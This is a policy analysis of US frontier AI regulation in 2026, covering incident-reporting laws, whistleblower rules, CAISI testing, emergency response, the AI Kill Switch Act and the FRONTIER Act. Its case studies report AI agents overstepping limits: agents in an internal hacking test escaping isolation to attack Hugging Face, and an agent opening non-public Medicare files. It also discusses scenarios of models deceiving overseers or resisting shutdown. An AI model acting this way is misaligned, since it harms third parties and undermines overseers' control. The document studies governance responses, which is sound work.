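Legislators have dealt with unreleased models mainly by requiring confidential reports. SB 53 requires larger developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) describes a similar requirement in Illinois's new law, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would impose nearly the same duty, but the Commerce Department would have to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

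These summaries may be the only regular information officials receive about models the public has never seen. But they do not include the underlying test results, and the developer decides how to assess the risk. The Institute for Progress notes that the California and New York laws require no disclosures specific to automated AI research. A company could hand most of its research to AI without having to report that it had done so.

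Representative Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. According to the Institute, it would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This could give officials a warning before any harm occurs. However, somebody would have to decide what "materially" means, and the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could measure such abilities reliably.

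### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law's definitions closely follow those in the other two. The table compares the three laws with the House discussion draft of June 2026 and its successor, the FRONTIER Act.

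| Law or bill | Trigger | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law; anonymized annual report | $1 million per violation |
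| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Definitions close to California's | 72 hours, with reasonable belief enough | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential reports; anonymized annual report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027, most duties by 2028) | Definitions close to California's | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Some reports exempt from disclosure; anonymized annual report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
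| June draft (federal, not enacted) | Unauthorized access to, tampering with or theft of weights; failure of risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | 15 days from discovery | Director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office; state attorneys general who opt in | Confidential reports; anonymized annual report | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, not enacted) | Unauthorized access to, tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception as in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | Confidential reports; anonymized annual report | $1 million per violation per day |

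SB 53 requires developers to report stolen model weights or loss of control only if the incident causes death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident. The most important difference in both House texts is that they drop this condition, so officials would hear about a theft while they might still be able to limit the damage.

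New York shortened its deadline for reporting incidents late in negotiations. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal had followed California's rules, which allowed 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the same standard in SB 315. New York's change matters because a company can investigate for weeks before it accepts that it has "discovered" anything.

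California requires a faster warning when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois and both House texts set the same deadline.

The incident reports can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's form has the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance information publisher. California's list doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, identify the people affected or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. New York's new office may be able to ask for more. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, describes a power to require follow-up after an incident.

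The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. PolicyRisk and Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat With Tough New Safety Law* (2026) give the higher New York and Illinois maximums for repeat violations, but these companies could easily afford even $3 million. A daily fine, as in the House texts, gives a company that has missed a deadline more reason to report soon. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty clause names only large ones.

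### Whistleblower protection

A company may fail to notice an incident, or be slow to report one that embarrasses it. Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or contractually silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter.

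Under this protection, once an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

California's AI act protects only whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found alarming evidence would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and may not help if the danger doesn't involve one. The AI act also does not protect covered employees who tell a journalist.

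New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting among the distinctive features of the Illinois law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and dangers to national security as well as legal violations.

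### A test case: the Australian Medicare files

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10. The company took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on the day in August.

The next table applies each reporting clause to these events as if the clause had been in force and the agent had run on a frontier model. It gives one deadline for the earliest possible date of discovery and one for the latest. Where the incident probably would not have counted under a clause, the table still gives the deadlines that would have applied if it had.

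| Law or bill | Would the incident have counted? | Notice due if discovered August 1 | Notice due if discovered August 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | August 16 | September 15 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not | August 4 | September 3 |
| June draft | Probably | August 16 | September 15 |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguable | August 4 | September 3 |

Only SB 53 was in force. Opening files does not in itself cause death or bodily injury, and this incident was far below the law's catastrophic threshold, which uses the same figures as the federal bills. The only trigger that might apply is deception, which would require evidence that the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, and had done so in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Institute for Progress similarly says that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI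 to disclose the Hugging Face breach.

The June draft would probably have applied because it covers safeguard failures, and any safeguards OpenAI had against its agents entering non-public systems failed. Whether the FRONTIER Act would apply depends on whether the agent's conduct was a "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. A company could argue that an agent pursuing its assigned task by an unauthorized route is still under control if staff can stop it.

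OpenAI's September 10 notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline no matter when in August the company discovered the incident. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if the discovery was on August 26 or later. The 72-hour period might also have started earlier than the table assumes, because it begins when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed it.

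A shorter deadline would not have reduced the first part of the delay. The deadline starts running only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can miss one for months without breaking the rule. SB 53 requires a developer's safety plan to describe how the developer identifies incidents, but it sets no standard for how quickly the developer should identify them.

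A report also might not have reached Australia. California officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. It also does not require a developer to notify the owner of the files.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Some large developers now accept some form of mandatory reporting. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state frontier AI laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But a federal law that copied California's reporting triggers would probably not cover the Medicare incident or the Hugging Face breach. Much of the dispute is therefore about which events companies must report and which they may report voluntarily.

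The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the industry's case for a narrow reporting duty in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The paper separates the continuous, voluntary exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and both from the work of containing an incident. The Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in the voluntary exchange. Its reasons are that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that companies would share less if doing so could expose them to penalties or further obligations.

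Kolt and colleagues think governments should receive information about near misses, and several of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed also wanted incident reports to cover them. According to SB 53's findings, voluntary disclosure had not been consistent or sufficient across developers, which is a reason to make it compulsory. For example, the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but so far they have piloted the exchange only among themselves. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements, though it gives no examples, and it is still exploring sharing with governments.

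The concern about the volume of reports is reasonable, since developers run very large numbers of agents and no network is perfectly secure. But serious incidents are easy to distinguish from minor ones, so a law could require developers to report when an agent reaches another organization's private files, and leave failed attempts to run a forbidden command to voluntary channels.

The June draft offers a different incentive. Information that a company shares with CAISI under the office's general program would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. These protections should make companies more candid, but they might also let a company stop regulators from using awkward facts by volunteering them first, unless officials could obtain the same facts another way.

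The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. This objection is stronger against detailed reports than against the short, plain statements these laws require. A company can write such a statement within 72 hours without knowing the root cause, and both California and the FRONTIER Act let it amend the report later.

### Public or confidential reports

California legislators justified keeping incident reports secret by finding that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report that describes how an agent got through a company's defenses could help someone repeat the attack. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to admit mistakes promptly.

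The Institute for Progress generally prefers public disclosure, except for especially sensitive material that only the federal government should see. Outside researchers could then check companies' claims and study patterns across incidents. The annual reports in the state laws and House texts are a poor substitute, because if a dozen companies file a handful of incident reports, researchers can learn almost nothing about what went wrong from an anonymized total. The Illinois report must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

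One way officials could reconcile these aims is to keep a report secret at first and publish an edited account later. Publishing a technical weakness is less dangerous once developers have fixed it, and the public still has an interest in knowing what happened. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires officials to publish such an account.

Another possibility is to share safety information with some outside experts without making it public. Kolt and colleagues propose giving vetted experts from universities and civil society the same information as participating developers, who would have access only if they contributed reports of their own. This arrangement would help researchers more than advocates, who could learn of a failure but might not be free to discuss it.

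### Detail and the risk of leaks

More detailed reports are more useful to officials, but also to thieves and competitors. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by sending information about training only to governments, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which information should be restricted this way. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safety measure, but it may also make the model more capable. A developer that explained the technique to its competitors would give away part of its product.

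The Institute for Progress thinks companies exaggerate this danger for general technical measures, because most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know them already. It cites no evidence of what Chinese companies know. Even so, the Institute opposes a legal duty to publish such measures and would leave that to the companies, except for breakthroughs that foreign rivals have not matched. It would require companies to publish only information about how they manage risk.

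Government offices can leak too, and one that collected unredacted safety plans and accounts of failed defenses from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues want any recipient to be independent and to have the security to protect what it receives, the technical skill to understand it, and the resources and legal authority to act on it. SB 53 and both House texts restrict access to reports on internal use to staff who need to know their contents. Kolt and colleagues also suggest dividing the material among specialist agencies, with cybersecurity reports going to one and biosecurity reports to another. That would limit the damage from a single leak, but it would also make it harder for any one office to notice a pattern across incidents.

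## What must governments be able to do in an AI emergency?

An incident report helps only if the office that receives it can understand and act on it. In an AI emergency, an AI system or someone using one is causing serious harm, or is about to, and officials have days or hours to respond. Republicans, Democrats, researchers and several large developers want governments to have more response capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, procedures and legal powers to respond to an emergency. They disagree about whether officials should be able to order a company to switch a model off.

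### Detection, assessment, decision and containment

Officials have to learn that something has gone wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and stop the harm.

| Task | Staff | Tools | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Officials who know the companies and can recognize a technical warning sign | Reporting channels, a staffed hotline, regular contact with developers' employees | Mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection |
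| Assessment | Engineers with experience of frontier models; specialists in hacking and biology | Secure computers for running the model, classified test data, the company's activity logs | Access to the model, records and witnesses |
| Decision | A named senior official with direct access to technical advisers | Written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills | Clear authority to decide, with defined grounds and a route of appeal |
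| Containment | Company engineers who run the model; government cybersecurity teams | Tested shutdown controls, backups for customers who depend on the model | Authority to order a restriction or halt and to verify it |

Assessment depends on people whom governments find hard to hire. Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, told a House subcommittee that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, Washington's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of the model's abilities. He wanted a team that could predict the abilities of unreleased models, combine intelligence reports with information from American developers, and forecast the effects on national security. Its members would need to have worked on frontier-scale models. Such people are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government, while the median federal scientist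 or engineer is over 45. Fist suggested housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can hire flexibly and pay relatively well.

Government also has knowledge that companies lack, and companies can't run some tests without it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points to tests that use classified data to judge whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

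### The 2024 proposals and what exists now

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the American government's readiness for three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the government would notice, what it could do and what was missing.

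The loss-of-control scenario begins with a company whose new AI system makes its research ten times faster. Under pressure from competitors, the company lets the system do much of that research unaided. Tests suggest that the system will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably, but evaluators don't believe they could tell if it was already doing so. Some employees are alarmed and don't know who in government to contact.

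Several of the study's ten proposals would give those employees someone to talk to. Officials would regularly interview developers' staff, as they do in nuclear security and aviation. Staff could also call a hotline whose operators are trained to recognize an AI emergency. Inspectors with access to security-related information would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. A dedicated preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Wasil and colleagues also proposed written plans, emergency drills, clearer responsibilities and ways to warn other countries quickly.

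Imagining an emergency can reveal gaps in preparation, such as a missing telephone number, but it cannot show how likely the emergency is or whether the hotline would help. Wasil and colleagues claim only that their scenarios are plausible. Most of their proposals would also waste little if the worst scenario never happened, since a trained operator could take a call about stolen model weights as easily as one about an AI system out of control.

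By the summer of 2026, the federal government had adopted parts of this program, mostly for cybersecurity:

- **Interviews and inspectors.** Government staff test some models under voluntary agreements. In August the Institute for Progress was still recommending that Congress let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, place its own staff inside frontier companies.
- **Hotline.** CSET has urged the federal government to set up a secure line for whistleblowers, but President Trump's June order on AI security does not create one.
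- **Preparedness unit.** The June order creates no such unit and divides its tasks among several agencies.
- **Drills.** A partnership between companies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run exercises on AI-related cyberattacks.

### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is part of NIST and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for national security risks before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Commerce Department announced the three later agreements in May, but the details then disappeared from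 its website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI cannot make an unwilling company hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release if it finds the results concerning. The June House draft would give CAISI a legal basis, but the office's guidelines would still be voluntary, according to Hujber's summary for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy.

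The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 and described it as a source of evidence, not a regulator. Like the American office, it tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation and has no statutory power to compel them. Davis Wright Tremaine says the foreign institutes that the American office was modeled on have "direct oversight", which overstates the British institute's legal position. The British government did start with more money than the American office, committing £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that the institute grew out of.

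American politicians have praised CAISI more readily than they have funded it. Congress gave the office $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to a letter from Members of the U.S. House (2026) requesting full funding for NIST. Budget slides from NIST (2026) put the figure at $11.0 million. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. Broadband Breakfast reported that the June House draft would provide $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, which is about nine times the current budget.

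The Institute's proposal comes to roughly $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $11 million would support about 24 people, though this is an estimate, not CAISI's actual headcount. NIST planned to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, a third of what the Institute wants. The increase was a sign that CAISI was a priority, because the administration was also asking Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

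Support from both parties has not yet closed the gap. At a committee session in July, Representative Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he said nobody could know exactly what the office would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop. The money in the House draft is also uncertain because the draft only authorizes it and Congress has to appropriate it separately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

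### Review before release

With Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump tried to organize government testing of the most capable models. He postponed the signing on May 21, saying he did not want to weaken the American position against China, and signed on June 2. The final order gives officials up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier version would have allowed up to 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

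The White House order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government early access to it. News reports generally described this as 30 days of access before public release, but under the order the period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", organizations that the government helps choose to receive it early. The order expressly rules out a mandatory license or approval for new models.

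The benchmark measures only hacking ability. On a plain reading, a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This priority is easier to apply to a criminal who tells an AI agent to attack someone than to a company whose agents do so without being told to.

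Officials completed the framework in early August and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished. Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who used them, and various officials would carry out the review instead of a single office.

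Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. There is much less reason to keep the procedure secret. State officials and allied governments would benefit from knowing whom to call in Washington, and an attacker would learn little from it.

Even a well-run review before release has limits. Fist doubts that such checks can stop dangerous abilities from spreading when developers around the world soon publish comparable open models. He would use the early warning from these checks to repair software and prepare other defenses before the ability spreads. The June order similarly creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software weaknesses and distribute the repairs. A review that starts 30 days before release may also come too late for an accident during development,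 which is when the Hugging Face breach happened.

### The Hugging Face breach

Officials were still writing the framework when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The timeline draws on OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Fortune's reporting on it and coverage of the response in Congress.

| Date | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents in an internal hacking test attack Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack |
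| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public knew about the breach but not OpenAI's role |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | OpenAI knew the likely source |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | Congress and the public knew the likely source |
| July 23 | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Outsiders still lacked a detailed independent account |
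| August 26 | OpenAI and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | Outsiders could compare the company's account with independent ones |

Private organizations did most of the work that the table of tasks assigns to government. Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR and Redwood supplied the outside assessment. METR's report described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated, about 700 of which joined the attack. These findings came out 44 days after the attack ended, which is fast for a technical investigation but far too slow to guide a response during an attack.

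After OpenAI's disclosure, the visible government response consisted mainly of proposals and inquiries. Obernolte said the breach "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September, Axios reported that month. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the White House framework included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents involving unreleased models. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, a decision the company made itself.

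A preparedness unit might have helped most between July 16 and July 20. It could have asked every frontier developer to check its agents' activity against what Hugging Face had found, and OpenAI might then have recognized its own agents sooner. The power to order a shutdown would have helped little in those four days unless officials already suspected a particular company. It could have mattered afterwards if OpenAI had refused to contain the agents or preserve the evidence.

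### Who should be in charge

Wasil and colleagues in 2024 and the Institute for Progress in 2026 asked the government to define each agency's responsibilities. Few people would object to that, but proposals differ on which agency should lead. CSET considers the Department of Homeland Security the natural leader of emergency preparations, because an AI emergency could spread across industries and the department already coordinates the agencies responsible for protecting them. The Institute wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the center of expertise, and would leave dangers such as disease or bank failures to the agencies that specialize in them.

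These proposals can fit together if Commerce assesses the model and Homeland Security manages the consequences. The bills before Congress don't divide the work this way, since the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would send incident reports to different departments. The June order lets the NSA decide which models are covered. A company facing an emergency might have to brief three agencies, and each could wait for another to act. The Institute argues that CAISI's independence and direct access to a senior official matter more than its size. That seems right for an emergency, when even a good assessment is little help if it reaches the decision-maker a week late.

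Testing has similar support in principle. The June order invites companies to submit models, and Anthropic and Google welcomed it. On the same day, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons, since compulsory reviews favor large, well-funded companies. The dispute is over whether the government should be able to compel companies, and it becomes sharper when the government wants to stop a model that people already use.

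### The power to order a halt

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026, H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to restrict or shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. People could support one measure without the other. The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

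An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders a proportionate response, which could range from suspending one account to shutting down the model.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and activity data, notifies users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks.
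4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to go to a federal appeals court.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, 20 times the maximum daily fine in the FRONTIER Act.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". The July 13 text is narrower, because the secretary must find that an incident has already happened. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the others don't require any harm: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model concealing something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and "loss of control", which includes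 any case of a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a minor malfunction.

Lawyers could disagree about whether the bill's exclusion for structured testing covers the Hugging Face breach. Because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, a government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached another company's systems. The company's lawyer could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term it does not define. If Congress wants the power to cover such breaches, it would be simpler to limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test.

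One objection to the bill is that a president could use it against disfavored companies. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes a similar concern about the June order from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The article adds that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court. The bill's compulsory halt could do a company much more damage than the order's voluntary review.

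The bill's safeguards are weak for a company that needs relief quickly. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, makes the secretary report to Congress and allows challenges in court. But the secretary hears the first appeal against the secretary's own order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. Congress could let the secretary act quickly and still limit abuse by making each order lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it.

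Another objection is that the government isn't competent to use the power. CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration has proposed cutting its budget by $707 million, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk. The bill would give CISA 90 days to write its first rules but includes no money. Consulting the secretary of commerce would bring in CAISI's expertise, but CAISI is small too. This is a strong argument for funding both offices before they need to use the power, but a weaker one against granting it, because without it officials could have good advice in an emergency and no legal way to act on it.

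Shutting down a model could itself cause harm if hospitals or banks depend on it. The bill therefore requires the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Moving customers to an earlier version should work as long as that version doesn't have the same fault.

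A shutdown order also cannot stop every copy of a model. Wasil and colleagues warned that stolen weights could severely limit the government's ability to respond, and published weights could do the same. The bill applies to companies that run models as a service, so it would not cover a developer that only offers weights for download. A shutdown order would still work on the largest companies' hosted models, but only while those companies control all the copies.

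Trump worried about the June order because he thought government intervention would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that worry applies more strongly to a compulsory power. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu predicts instead that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers. Neither side offers evidence. A company that runs its model on computers it controls could probably meet the technical requirement at little expense, since it can already stop serving customers. The risk of an unexpected order would be a greater burden, and that risk depends on how narrowly Congress defines an incident.

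The case for giving governments a legal power to stop a dangerous model is that a company may disagree with officials about the danger, or fear losing customers to a competitor if it stops first. Companies may say they would stop without being ordered to, and OpenAI did move to contain its agents on the day it traced the attack to them.

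## How far should regulation go?

Even if Congress gives officials the power to halt a dangerous model, it must still decide what developers have to do before an emergency. By late 2026, proposals in Washington ranged from voluntary commitments to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems, with compulsory disclosure, outside audits, liability and government approval in between. Many politicians support more than one of these. Senator Hawley, for example, has sponsored both a liability bill and a bill for government testing before release.

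### Voluntary commitments

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

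1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that prevent it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves more room for legislation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its statement that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into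 laws or regulations".

The case for going no further begins with the companies' knowledge. They understand their models better than legislators do and can change their controls within days. They also have a reason to be careful, because a serious accident would cost them customers. A law written now might require the wrong precautions and slow American companies while foreign competitors catch up. On these premises, Congress should wait until experience shows which controls work. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Representative Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, recommends "letting the private sector see how they can compete and make it grow". Trump wrote that the regulation some industry leaders wanted would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

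The premise about incentives is the weakest. A company would bear only part of the losses from a disaster, and it may lose business to a competitor if it delays a release to fix a fault. The accord also has no penalty for a company that dismisses its auditor. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and claims that none has taken "meaningful steps" to honor them. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI paused training in August, though the company alone decided when to resume. Supporters of the accord can fairly reply that it got six leading companies to accept outside auditors while Congress was still arguing over drafts.

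### Mandatory transparency

A transparency law, such as California's, requires disclosure but leaves most safety decisions to the company. Supporters argue that outsiders can't judge the risks without information that only companies have, and that nobody yet knows which technical standards should be legally required. They add that disclosure costs a company much less than delaying a release. They conclude that Congress should start with disclosure and use what it learns to decide whether to go further.

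Many advocacy groups consider this insufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wrote that the visibility companies now offer voluntarily "will continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards". They want government to write those standards and independent auditors to check the models.

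Their criticism also applies to compulsory disclosure, because a company could publish an alarming test result and still release the model. A defender could reply that customers, courts and legislators can act on what a company publishes, and that a company would break the law if it broke its own published plan. But the company writes that plan, and a weak plan would weaken this reply.

Advocates want more openness from government too. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the secret framework that officials use to review new models.

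### Independent audits and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would combine disclosure with outside audits, fines and a power to suspend development. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Obernolte says it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers "clear rules of the road". The U.S. House of Representatives text divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

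| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties, apart from incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a risk plan; hire an outside auditor every year |
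| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Risk plans would cover much the same topics as California's, including how test results affect the decision to release a model or use it internally. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans. To register, a large developer would have to disclose its main owners and pay a fee. The bill doesn't expressly allow officials to refuse a complete filing, so registration would not be a form of approval.

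An auditor checks each year whether the company follows its plan. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

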